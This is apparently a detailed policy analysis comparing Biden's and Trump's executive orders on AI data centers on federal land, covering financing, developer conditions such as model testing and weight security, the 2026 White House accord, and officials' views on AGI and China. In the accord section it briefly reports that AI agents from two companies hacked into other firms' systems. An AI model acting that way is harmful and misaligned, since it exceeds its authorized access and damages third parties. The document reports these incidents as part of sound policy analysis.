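Biden's order offered developers little federal money. Section 8(g) gave agencies with lending powers 180 days to study whether they could use those powers for AI infrastructure on federal sites, including factories that make grid equipment. If so, they were to tell developers what was available. Biden also told the Energy Department to consider buying transformers and reselling them later, so that American manufacturers could be sure of enough demand to expand.

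In section 3 of his order, Trump offered broader support by directing the Commerce Department to launch a financial support program for large projects. The program could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce, which helps the developer borrow money to build it. But Trump set no budget or deadline for the program, and its funding depends on Congress appropriating the money.

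This offer is hard to reconcile with the Pledge, in which companies promise to pay the full cost of their energy "no matter what". A grant or tax break for a data center's power plant could keep the cost off households' electricity bills but still make them pay through their taxes. A loan carries less risk for the public, provided the developer repays it.

The main funding announced for the power plants at the two largest Energy Department sites came from outside Section 3. The department describes Paducah as privately funded, and the money for Portsmouth's gas plants came through the trade agreement with Japan. One federal loan with a clear link to data centers is the $1 billion that the department announced in November 2025 to help Constellation restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, an existing plant on private land in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's output.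 The loan came from a program that predates both presidents' orders.

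## Safety, security and labor conditions on developers

Besides seeking clean power from companies that built on federal land, Biden wanted them to work with government scientists on testing AI models, protect those models from theft and disclose their investors. Trump removed these conditions in July 2025, along with Biden's preference for developers with high labor standards. In 2026 his administration expanded federal oversight of advanced models through voluntary agreements unconnected to federal land. These agreements reach more companies than Biden's leases probably would have, but the most prominent, a September 2026 agreement with six companies, has no enforcement mechanism.

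### What Biden wanted in return for land

In the Federal Register text of Order 14141, labor standards are a factor for choosing among applicants (section 4(g)), and the other conditions below are terms of the winners' leases (section 4(h)).

| Condition | Section | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 4(h)(v) | Sign an agreement to cooperate on evaluations |
| Security | 4(h)(iv) | Follow standards chosen by the Commerce Department |
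| Investors | 4(h)(vi) | Report investments, and limit some investors' involvement if officials asked |
| Government access | 4(h)(vii) | Commit to offering models for national security work |
| Spare computing power | 4(h)(viii) | Write a plan for offering it to small firms |
| US-made chips | 4(h)(x) | Buy an "appropriate share", or write a plan to qualify them for use |
| High labor standards | 4(g)(viii) | Nothing, but good plans would help an applicant win |

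The testing agreement was to be with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and cover any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. Its purpose was to assess "national-security or other significant risks". Biden did not require models to pass a test, and he gave AISI no power to delay a release.

The testing term applied to whoever owned or operated the data center, so it would have suited some of today's projects poorly. At Paducah that would be Brookfield, an investment firm whose customers will bring the models. Brookfield could have signed the agreement, but AISI would have learned little unless Brookfield's contracts required those customers to cooperate.

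The security term was meant partly to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them gets the trained model without paying for the training. Biden wanted developers to follow cyber, supply chain and physical security standards, which the Commerce Department would choose after consulting the military, the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence. AISI was also to write security guidelines for frontier training.

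The investor term required developers to report who was investing in the site or the models running there, so that officials could judge the security risks. The defense or energy secretary could then have told a developer to limit an investor's role or its own use of that investor's money.

Developers were to offer their models to the government at market rates or better and take part in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. Where feasible, they also had to supply models in a way that did not tie the government to a single vendor.

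The conditions on spare computing power and chips had economic aims. Startups and small firms were to get nondiscriminatory access to computing power that a site did not need for frontier training. The chip condition applied only to AI developers that both owned and operated their data centers, so it would not have applied to an investment firm like Brookfield.

On labor, officials were to consider whether an applicant planned to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a project labor agreement, a collective bargaining agreement that sets employment terms before hiring begins. They were also to consider how it planned to address labor risks from AI, presumably including job losses. An applicant with weak labor plans could still have won a lease because of its funding or experience. A winner's wage promises would have been binding only if officials wrote them into the lease.

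### How much discretion officials had

Biden qualified both lists but made the lease terms harder to avoid. Officials had to weigh a selection factor only to the extent that the defense and energy secretaries agreed it promoted national defense, national security or the public interest. If the secretaries saw no such benefit in project labor agreements, officials could ignore that factor.

By contrast, officials had to include each of the lease terms unless they concluded that it conflicted with one of those same goals or that they lacked the legal authority to impose it. The words "as appropriate" gave them some further discretion.

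If Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had held Biden's competition on schedule, he could have given labor standards no weight and accepted a two-page plan for sharing computing power without breaking the order. He would have had a much harder time arguing that protecting model weights was inconsistent with national security. Even so, probably only Trump could have made him comply.

### What Trump removed, and the reason he gave

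Trump's Order 14318 contains none of the seven conditions. The closest wording in the Federal Register text is in section 9(b), which makes military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so the phrase seems to concern the risks a data center might bring to a base more than the theft of a model from the data center.

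Trump kept the goal of making more chips in the United States, but he pursued it by helping chip factories, without requiring data center developers to buy the chips. Under his order, large chip plants can qualify for the same faster permits and possible financial support as data centers.

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House gave its reason for the revocation in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House said Biden's order would have saddled developers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

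The White House's description of Biden's order is fair on climate, given the order's rule on new clean power. The DEI part is harder to match to the order. Neither section 4(g) nor 4(h) sets a diversity rule for developers, and the White House did not cite a clause. It may have meant the labor standards, the help for small firms, or the consultations with tribes and local communities.

The White House did not explain why it dropped the security conditions. Protecting model weights and screening investors would have made it harder for China to obtain American AI, a goal Trump shared. His staff may have found it easier to revoke the whole order than to keep only the parts they liked. They may also have thought AI companies already had enough reason to guard their models.

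### Terms that returned in individual deals

Agencies can still negotiate some of these conditions in individual leases, as the Army has done for a share of the computing power at Fort Bliss and Dugway. But the Army's share is for military use, whereas Biden wanted spare computing power to help startups.

In its November 2026 offer, the Army preferred data centers built to Top Secret standards, which would probably protect model weights well. But this was only a preference in one competition, whereas Biden had wanted a security standard at every site.

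The investor term in Biden's Order 14141 would have required SB Energy, the Portsmouth project's developer, to report its Japanese ownership and the Japanese money for the project's gas plants. It would also have let the energy secretary limit SoftBank's involvement. The secretary would have had little reason to do so, because Japan is a close ally and the money came through Trump's trade agreement. Most of the other developers on federal sites had no confirmed lease in December 2026, so agencies could still add terms on investors, chips or model security.

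### Model testing without land

The Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the month before Trump revoked Order 14141. The new name omits "safety", but the center kept a role in testing models. In May 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials evaluate their new models before release. CAISI would coordinate the work and assess risks from cyberattacks, misuse and other threats to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

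These agreements cover much of what Biden's testing requirement would have covered. The main difference is that the companies volunteered, whereas Biden would have made testing a condition of using a federal site.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, also gained access to models without offering land in return. In May 2026 it announced agreements to use the technology of eight leading AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Biden's access term would have covered only models that companies developed at federal sites.

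By then the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said this could be a "significant pivot". In the group's statement, *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) described Mythos, Anthropic's latest model at the time, as a wake-up call because of the damage it could have done to the internet and the economy.

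Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. He signed the final version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes this version as scaled back.

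The order sets up a voluntary process. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's capability in cyber operations. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The company and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

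AGORA's text of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult CAISI's parent agency. The order is also narrower than Biden's testing term, which covered any significant risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not be a covered frontier model.

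Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's cooperation with industry. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described a bigger change, calling the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. CAISI's agreements a month earlier make "first" doubtful, but the order came from the president himself and involved the intelligence agencies.

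Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process, which put the deadline at the start of August. That week the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller AI developers. On September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the companies have agreed to while the rules stay private.

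### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, which is what Trump means by "super intelligence," as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

The administration was under pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a mid-September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

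Under the one-page accord, each company is to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. An outside auditor is to check whether the controls work, and a board committee is to review the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

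The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some with a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

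### Whether the two administrations moved closer on AI risk

Trump's position has changed since January 2025, when he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI safety order. By late 2026 his administration had arranged to test advanced models before release and was setting dates for companies to hire auditors.

These arrangements also apply more widely than Biden's leases would have. A company could have avoided Biden's terms by building on private land, but OpenAI signed the accord as a company, so its commitments apply whether it runs models on the federal part of the Portsmouth campus, on the farmland next door or in another state.

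Biden's testing term was also fairly mild. Neither that term nor Trump's June order requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in a test. On this point, the two presidents differ less than Trump's talk of "top-down" regulation suggests.

But Biden's terms would have had legal force. A lease is a contract, so the government could have sued a developer that refused to cooperate with AISI. If a company ignores the accord, Trump can criticize it or ask Congress for a law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected incidents like the recent hacks to have greater consequences as models improve.

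The two presidents may also have acted for different reasons. Biden wanted testing in place before the first frontier data center opened on federal land. Trump's main steps followed the release of a powerful hacking model and then break-ins by AI agents, and he signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections. He may have been responding to events and public anger without coming to share Biden's view of the risks. If so, his interest in oversight could fade as that pressure eases.

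Even people close to the accord disagree about how much it changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interpreted Sacks's statement as declaring the job done.

The two administrations have moved closer on whether the government should examine advanced models, but they still differ on whether it should be able to make companies cooperate. Trump has not restored comparable labor standards. He has also kept oversight of models separate from data center construction. Under the terms announced so far, a company that fails to hire an auditor by December 31 would not lose its place on a federal site. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and repeated his support for building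 data centers quickly.

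## What officials believed about AGI and the race with China

Officials in both administrations believed the US must out-build China and other rivals in AI. The evidence that both believed AGI was imminent is much weaker. Some of Biden's advisers expected AI to become far more powerful within a few years, although they said so most clearly after leaving office. Trump's advisers were divided, and at least one publicly rejected the idea that AGI was near. The two administrations also differed over what winning meant. Biden's officials cared most about who would develop the best models, while Trump's cared more about whose technology the world would use.

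### What Biden's officials said in office

Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, less than three months before Order 14141. In it, he gave his reasons for building AI infrastructure in the United States. He wrote that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating". He listed these forces as better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger sets of training data. He also wrote that AI might "continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This wording allows for AGI but doesn't forecast it, since the chatbots of 2024 could already do many kinds of tasks.

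Biden was more definite about rivals. Competitors were "working hard to catch up", he wrote, and might soon put more into research than American developers could match without supportive government policies. He argued that the US had to keep building the most advanced AI computing infrastructure to stay ahead. He therefore told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for that infrastructure and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and data links it would need. This argument makes up most of the case for Order 14141 and doesn't depend on any claim about AGI.

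Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to an audience of military leaders on the day Biden signed it. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, described a spectrum of expert opinion. At one end, people thought AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, perhaps bringing a historic change "well within this decade". Those at the other end thought progress had stalled or soon would, so the main task was to apply existing AI. Sullivan said the government had to prepare for "the entire spectrum of possibilities", without choosing between these views.

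An official can prepare for AGI without believing it is imminent. For example, someone who saw a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2028 might still want large training sites ready by then.

Sullivan was less tentative about electricity. He said the US would risk falling behind if it did not add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" in the next few years. He also named China, which was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year while US funding for non-defense research had fallen.

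Other officials described the goal as a lead over rivals. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) said that keeping US leadership in "the most advanced AI models" would be vital to national security in the coming years. Her wording doesn't show whether she believed AGI was close, since a country can want the most advanced models either way.

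In the opening section of Executive Order 14141, Biden wrote that competitors were already "racing to take the lead in AI development and adoption". He also wanted to keep adversaries from using "powerful future systems" against the US, and to avoid depending on other countries' data centers. He didn't name China or AGI in that section.

Navtej Dhillon, a White House economic official, was more specific than Biden with reporters that day and singled out China as a potential competitor, according to AFP's *Biden issues order to boost AI infrastructure in US* (2025). Dhillon said it was a "bipartisan imperative" that the US not repeat past errors by "letting critical technologies go overseas". This was an argument for keeping an industry at home and was not specific to AI. Vice President Kamala Harris also spoke of competitive advantage, national security and clean energy in her White House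 statement, but did not mention China or AGI.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, expected leading developers to want data centers of up to five gigawatts for training models by around 2028 (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*). He was forecasting what companies would ask for, which is easier to predict than what their models would be able to do.

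Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), linked the order's timing to a chip export rule that Biden had announced the day before. In CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure*, he called the two a "one-two punch." The rule gave companies a reason to build in the US, which made sense only if they could get sites and power there.

Sullivan came closer to saying that AGI was imminent at one of his last press briefings, in January 2025. A reporter asked him to name the greatest national security threat facing the next administration. He said China or Russia would be easy answers, but chose the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" of AI's effects on the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. He then said of the race with China, "We have to stay ahead."

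Biden's officials also emphasized China when they spoke anonymously. Axios reporters wrote that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These conversations are useful evidence because the officials were in office at the time and did not have to defend their words under their own names. But they were talking to journalists and may have been trying to shape the coverage.

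### What Biden's advisers said after leaving

The clearest statements about advanced AI arriving soon come from interviews officials gave after leaving office. By then they knew how AI had developed in the meantime, and some had new employers.

Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on Order 14141, explained its reasoning in March 2025 in *Energy*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk. He said the computing power used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it 64 to 125 times in three years. Even allowing for more efficient chips, he expected frontier training to need gigawatts of electricity within a few years. The order was meant to enable construction of the training sites the US would need "to maintain its lead" if current trends continued.

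The host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether geothermal power could arrive in time, since "AGI's coming soon". Della Rocca gave dates for different kinds of geothermal plants without accepting or disputing the premise. His own argument depended on a trend in computing power. If that trend continued, companies would need the sites even if the resulting models fell well short of AGI.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, went further that same month in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). He said that Biden's team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", which would not arrive while they were in office, so the next administration would have to deal with it. Klein described policy discussions that began from the premise that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two to three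 years away.

This is some of the best evidence that expectations of AGI influenced Biden's late AI policies. It suggests that at least one senior adviser saw those policies as preparation for something much bigger than the AI of 2024. But Buchanan was describing the team's work in general, not why it chose to lease federal land.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that Biden's limits on chip exports to China "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), but he wouldn't advise it to give up the lead in AI either. By then he was advising Anthropic and other AI companies.

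Buchanan's firmest belief was that AI models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. Research on "scaling laws" convinced him of this between 2018 and 2020. The belief doesn't imply a date for AGI, but anyone who holds it and also believes in a race with China has reason to see that race as a contest over chips, buildings and electricity rather than software. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that China was "crushing" the US on energy production.

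Chhabra, who by September 2025 was head of national security policy at Anthropic, was more explicit about timing. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said "you'll see transformative capabilities over the next three years". He added that listeners should discount that forecast somewhat, but that even a 60 or 70% chance would matter greatly for national strategy, and that the US should not let the race with China become close. He called this "our perspective", apparently meaning Anthropic's. The company had an interest in the forecast because it wanted the government to remove obstacles to power and permits. When Schneider asked how much such possibilities had affected earlier policymaking, Chhabra talked about what AI could already do in coding and hacking.

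Chhabra also gave a reason why official documents might not mention AGI even if officials had it in mind. He said that when Biden limited chip exports in 2022, a big focus was where language models were heading, but the easiest argument for people to understand was that the same chips could help design nuclear weapons. Officials may have made a similar choice in 2025 and justified large training sites by the race with China because more people would accept that reason.

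Sullivan himself still put China first. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he described frontier AI as a source of military and intelligence power and said the US "should never surrender" that edge to China or another rival. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, an item on the news aggregator Briefly, describes a planning exercise he organized in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might unfold. The possibilities included trade wars, real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. If that account is right, he treated AGI as one scenario within a plan about China, much as he did in public two years later.

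### What Trump's officials said

Trump's officials spoke of a race with China from the start. On inauguration day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said R1 showed the race was "very competitive". He cited R1 to defend Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110, arguing that Biden had restricted American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

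Vice President JD Vance expressed a similar view at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said the US would win the AI future by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. He also rejected the idea that AI would inevitably replace workers. Someone who expected machines to match people at all intellectual work within a few years would be unlikely to take that position. He spoke a good deal about industry, energy and jobs.

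Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project that month while visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Oak Ridge had enriched uranium for the project, which built the first atomic bombs. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project Two", Wright said, according to Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure*. He said the US had to win this race as it had won the first, and could lose it "if we don't get energy right".

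The comparison to the Manhattan Project could imply a belief in AGI. The original project aimed to build a decisive weapon before Germany did, and some people think the first country to develop AGI would gain a similar advantage. Others had already used the comparison in that sense. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

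But Wright was explaining why the country needed more energy, in a town that the Manhattan Project had built. He used the phrase again in July 2025 when he announced the four Energy Department sites, and this time "the next Manhattan Project" meant securing American leadership in both AI and energy. The department also hoped that the sites would make the grid more reliable and reduce energy costs. These are ordinary goals for an energy secretary, and none of them requires AGI. The comparison also fits the program poorly, because the government paid for and ran the Manhattan Project, while private companies are to finance and operate most of these data centers.

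The White House published its AI Action Plan the day before that announcement. Its first line describes the US as in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to a participant at a Shanghai conference cited by Transformer. The plan called for faster infrastructure projects, fewer regulations and wide adoption of American technology. Sacks similarly defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American rather than Chinese chips, models and software.

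Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer reports that several other officials and advisers also doubted that AGI was imminent, though views within the administration were divided.

Trump's own aims also seem to have been largely commercial. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) reported that he wanted to use the American lead to bring other countries onto US systems and to attract foreign investment for AI infrastructure at home. An OpenAI official who had worked closely with the administration praised the strategy, but this is weak evidence that it was working, because OpenAI stood to benefit from the investment. The reported aims do fit the later deal with Japan at Portsmouth.

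Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, and in September 2026 he told federal agencies to do the same, so his use of the term is not evidence of when he expects AGI.

### Frontier training or any large AI load

The presidents' different ideas of winning may help explain one of the largest differences between their orders. In Order 14141, Biden reserved data center sites on federal land for facilities capable of developing frontier models. Trump's Order 14318 covers any facility that adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and synthetic data is computer-generated material, often used to train other models.

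A 150-megawatt data center that ran a customer service chatbot and trained no models would be large enough for Trump's order. Under Biden's order, a company could have leased a federal site for it only if the data center could also be used to develop a state-of-the-art model "within a reasonable time frame". It would probably have failed that test, because leading developers were expected to want as much as five gigawatts for training by 2028.

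The frontier requirement does not show a belief in AGI, because Biden defined the frontier relative to the best models of the day. The first AGI would presumably come from a frontier training site, but if AI progress stalled in 2026, the best model of 2027 would still be a frontier model. The definition therefore worked equally well at both ends of Sullivan's spectrum.

Della Rocca gave a more practical reason for the focus on training. He told ChinaTalk that building a few gigawatt-scale training sites was a separate problem from building a wider network of smaller data centers where people could use the models. The order directly addressed the first problem, though some of its measures would also help with the second. He thought federal land suited the very large sites because developers could avoid many state and local land-use permits that slow construction, even though they would need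 additional federal ones.

Buchanan and Chhabra each divided the contest with China into much the same three races: to develop the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to use, especially in national security. The frontier requirement makes most sense for the first race. Trump's broader definition suits the other two better, because a country that wants the world to use its AI needs a lot of computing power for inference.

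Biden and Trump gave priority to different kinds of data center, but their concerns overlapped. Biden's officials also considered deployment, and Sullivan warned in October 2024 that the US could have the best models and still lose if rivals deployed theirs faster. Trump's order covers data centers for frontier training along with all other kinds.

### Which belief the two administrations shared

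The table compares what officials emphasized while they were in office.

| Date | Statement | What was at stake in AI | Rival | Economic or energy aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2024 | NSM-25 | A lead in AI that may become "more powerful and general-purpose" | "Strategic competitors" | Clean power, faster permits |
| October 24, 2024 | Sullivan's speech | A lead, whether progress speeds up or stalls | China | Clean power |
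| January 14, 2025 | Order 14141 | "Future frontier AI" | "Competitors" | Clean energy, small companies, workers |
| February 2025 | Wright at Oak Ridge | "Manhattan Project Two" | A race, with no rival named | More American energy |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | "Global dominance" | A race, with no rival named in the opening line | Faster construction, wide adoption |
| July 23, 2025 | Order 14318 | "Technological dominance" | None named | Manufacturing, prosperity |
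| July 24, 2025 | Wright on the four sites | "AI and energy leadership" | The "global AI race" | Lower energy costs, a more reliable grid |
| December 11, 2025 | Order 14365, on state AI laws | "Supremacy" | "Adversaries" | Less state regulation |

Every entry refers to a race or a rival except Order 14318, and even that order aims to move the US "further into the lead". None of the quotations refers to AGI. In Order 14365, Trump wrote that the country was still "in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which someone could believe whether they expected AGI within a few years or not for decades.

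Some observers still think that AGI was the real motive, at least under Biden. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to develop it would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, even a year's delay in building the largest training sites could be disastrous. These beliefs could explain Biden's focus on frontier training, his security rules for model weights and his hurry late in his term. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the research groups it names as influences on Biden's team.

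Biden's clean-power rule is the main evidence against this view. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster construction, told ChinaTalk that developers could not build gas plants with carbon capture in time. Officials who thought the country's future depended on finishing the sites by the end of 2027 might have allowed ordinary gas plants from the start. Biden's team may have expected solar power and batteries to be fast enough, or relied on the clause that let officials relax the rule. But the rule suggests that AGI was not their only priority.

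Trump's record is even harder to explain by a belief in AGI. His removal of the clean-power rule is little evidence that he put speed first, since he opposed Biden's climate policy anyway. He also opened the program to data centers that do no frontier training and dropped the requirement to protect model weights. Fist argued that companies underinvest in security because it is expensive and a company that pays for it may fall behind its competitors. An official who feared China and expected AGI soon would have had a strong reason to keep the security requirement.

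The assumption that the US is in a race with China explains more of the shared policy than beliefs about AGI do, and it requires fewer assumptions. Someone who believes that China is competing for the lead in AI, and that better AI needs more computing power, has reason enough to offer land and faster permits, regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. The race assumption also appears in both administrations' public statements, in the anonymous conversations of January 2025 and in the later interviews.

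Competition with China can be used to justify almost anything. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Biden's officials cited it to support clean power and model testing, and Trump's cited it to oppose regulation. An official who wanted to help an AI company, or to find a new use for an old uranium plant, could have given the same reason. The public statements show that both administrations considered the race a persuasive argument, but they are weaker evidence that it was the real motive in each case.

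The race may also differ from what officials imagined. China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy, according to Transformer. In a later five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI. If these plans reflect China's priorities, Trump's officials described the contest more accurately when they spoke of spreading technology than Biden's did when they focused on the frontier. Officials in both administrations still acted as though the US could lose, and that belief could drive policy even if it was mistaken.

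## What carried over inside the government, and what companies wanted

Trump's Energy Department offered its own land for data centers within 11 weeks of his inauguration. It already had Biden's Executive Order 14141, experienced staff, old leasing powers and a recent program to copy, and its April 2025 notice repeats phrases from the order. The belief in a race with China could explain why both presidents wanted data centers built quickly, but not how the department acted so soon. OpenAI and other companies also sought help from both administrations, but there is little public evidence that they asked for federal land.

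### Order 14141 under Trump

Two days after Biden signed Order 14141, some Republicans were saying it fit their goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025). Trump had promised to scrap Biden's AI policies, but he also wanted more energy production and data centers. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the order could help keep the US at the forefront of AI and should survive under Trump.

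On January 21, 2025, Trump's first full day in office, a reporter asked him whether he would rescind the order that opened federal land to data centers and energy production. "No, I wouldn't do that," Trump said. "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025).

His answer is good evidence that he supported offering federal land, but much weaker evidence that he supported the rest of the order. Trump first had to ask which centers the reporter meant, and the question mentioned none of Biden's conditions, so he may have been reacting to a one-sentence description. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) called the order a rare bit of common ground between the administrations. *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (Government Technology, 2025)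 reported that Joseph Majkut, an energy analyst at CSIS, expected Trump to relax the clean-energy requirements. Six months later, Trump broke his word and revoked the whole order, but he continued to offer federal land.

Agencies missed most of the order's early deadlines while it was in force. Neither the Energy Department nor the Defense Department opened a competition by March 31 or named winners by June 30. It is unclear whether either department met the first deadline, to identify sites by February 28, because the order as published in the Federal Register did not require them to announce their sites until they opened the competitions.

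The Energy Department came closest to meeting the schedule in Biden's order. It published its list of 16 sites on April 3, but an official had signed the notice on March 21, ten days before the competitions were due. Los Alamos National Laboratory described its entry as a response to "this call", which suggests that headquarters had asked the laboratories for proposals earlier. That request may well have gone out in February, when the order's first deadline was approaching. The order appears to have prompted both the department's work and the Air Force's search, although both agencies fell behind its schedule.

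### Biden's wording in the April 2025 notice

The department's request for information never mentions Biden's Order 14141. It cites Trump's Order 14179, on AI leadership, which does not deal with federal land. Outside observers immediately connected the request to Biden. Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) reported that the idea came from his order, and Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025) called the request "largely consistent" with that order, except that the request did not require clean power.

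Biden's order called for leases under which non-federal parties would "bear all responsibility" for costs, including those of "transmission providers or transmission organizations". Both phrases also appear in the Department of Energy notice, in a passage about who might pay for construction and grid upgrades. The order defines the two transmission terms separately, while the notice uses them without explanation.

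The similar target dates could be a coincidence, but the shared phrases about transmission costs are much less likely to be one. The department's staff almost certainly worked from Biden's order.

Some of the laboratories also appear to have used terms from Biden's order. The entry for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory refers to "the proposed frontier AI data center", and the National Energy Technology Laboratory offered to host "frontier AI infrastructure", both of which the order defines. The main text of the notice does not use the word "frontier". Headquarters may have avoided it deliberately, or may simply have wanted to attract a wider range of projects.

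Several of Biden's conditions reappeared as questions for companies:

| Subject | Biden's Order 14141 | April 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Developers pay all of them | Developers might pay all of them |
| Power | New clean power, matched by the hour | Which energy technologies interest developers, including nuclear, geothermal and fossil fuels? |
| Chips | Buy an appropriate share made in the US, or plan to qualify them | Which components, including chips, could US factories make? |
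| Spare computing power | Plan to offer it to startups and small firms | Could developers share it with government or university researchers? |
| Labor | Preference for high standards | What workforce would a project need? |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned |

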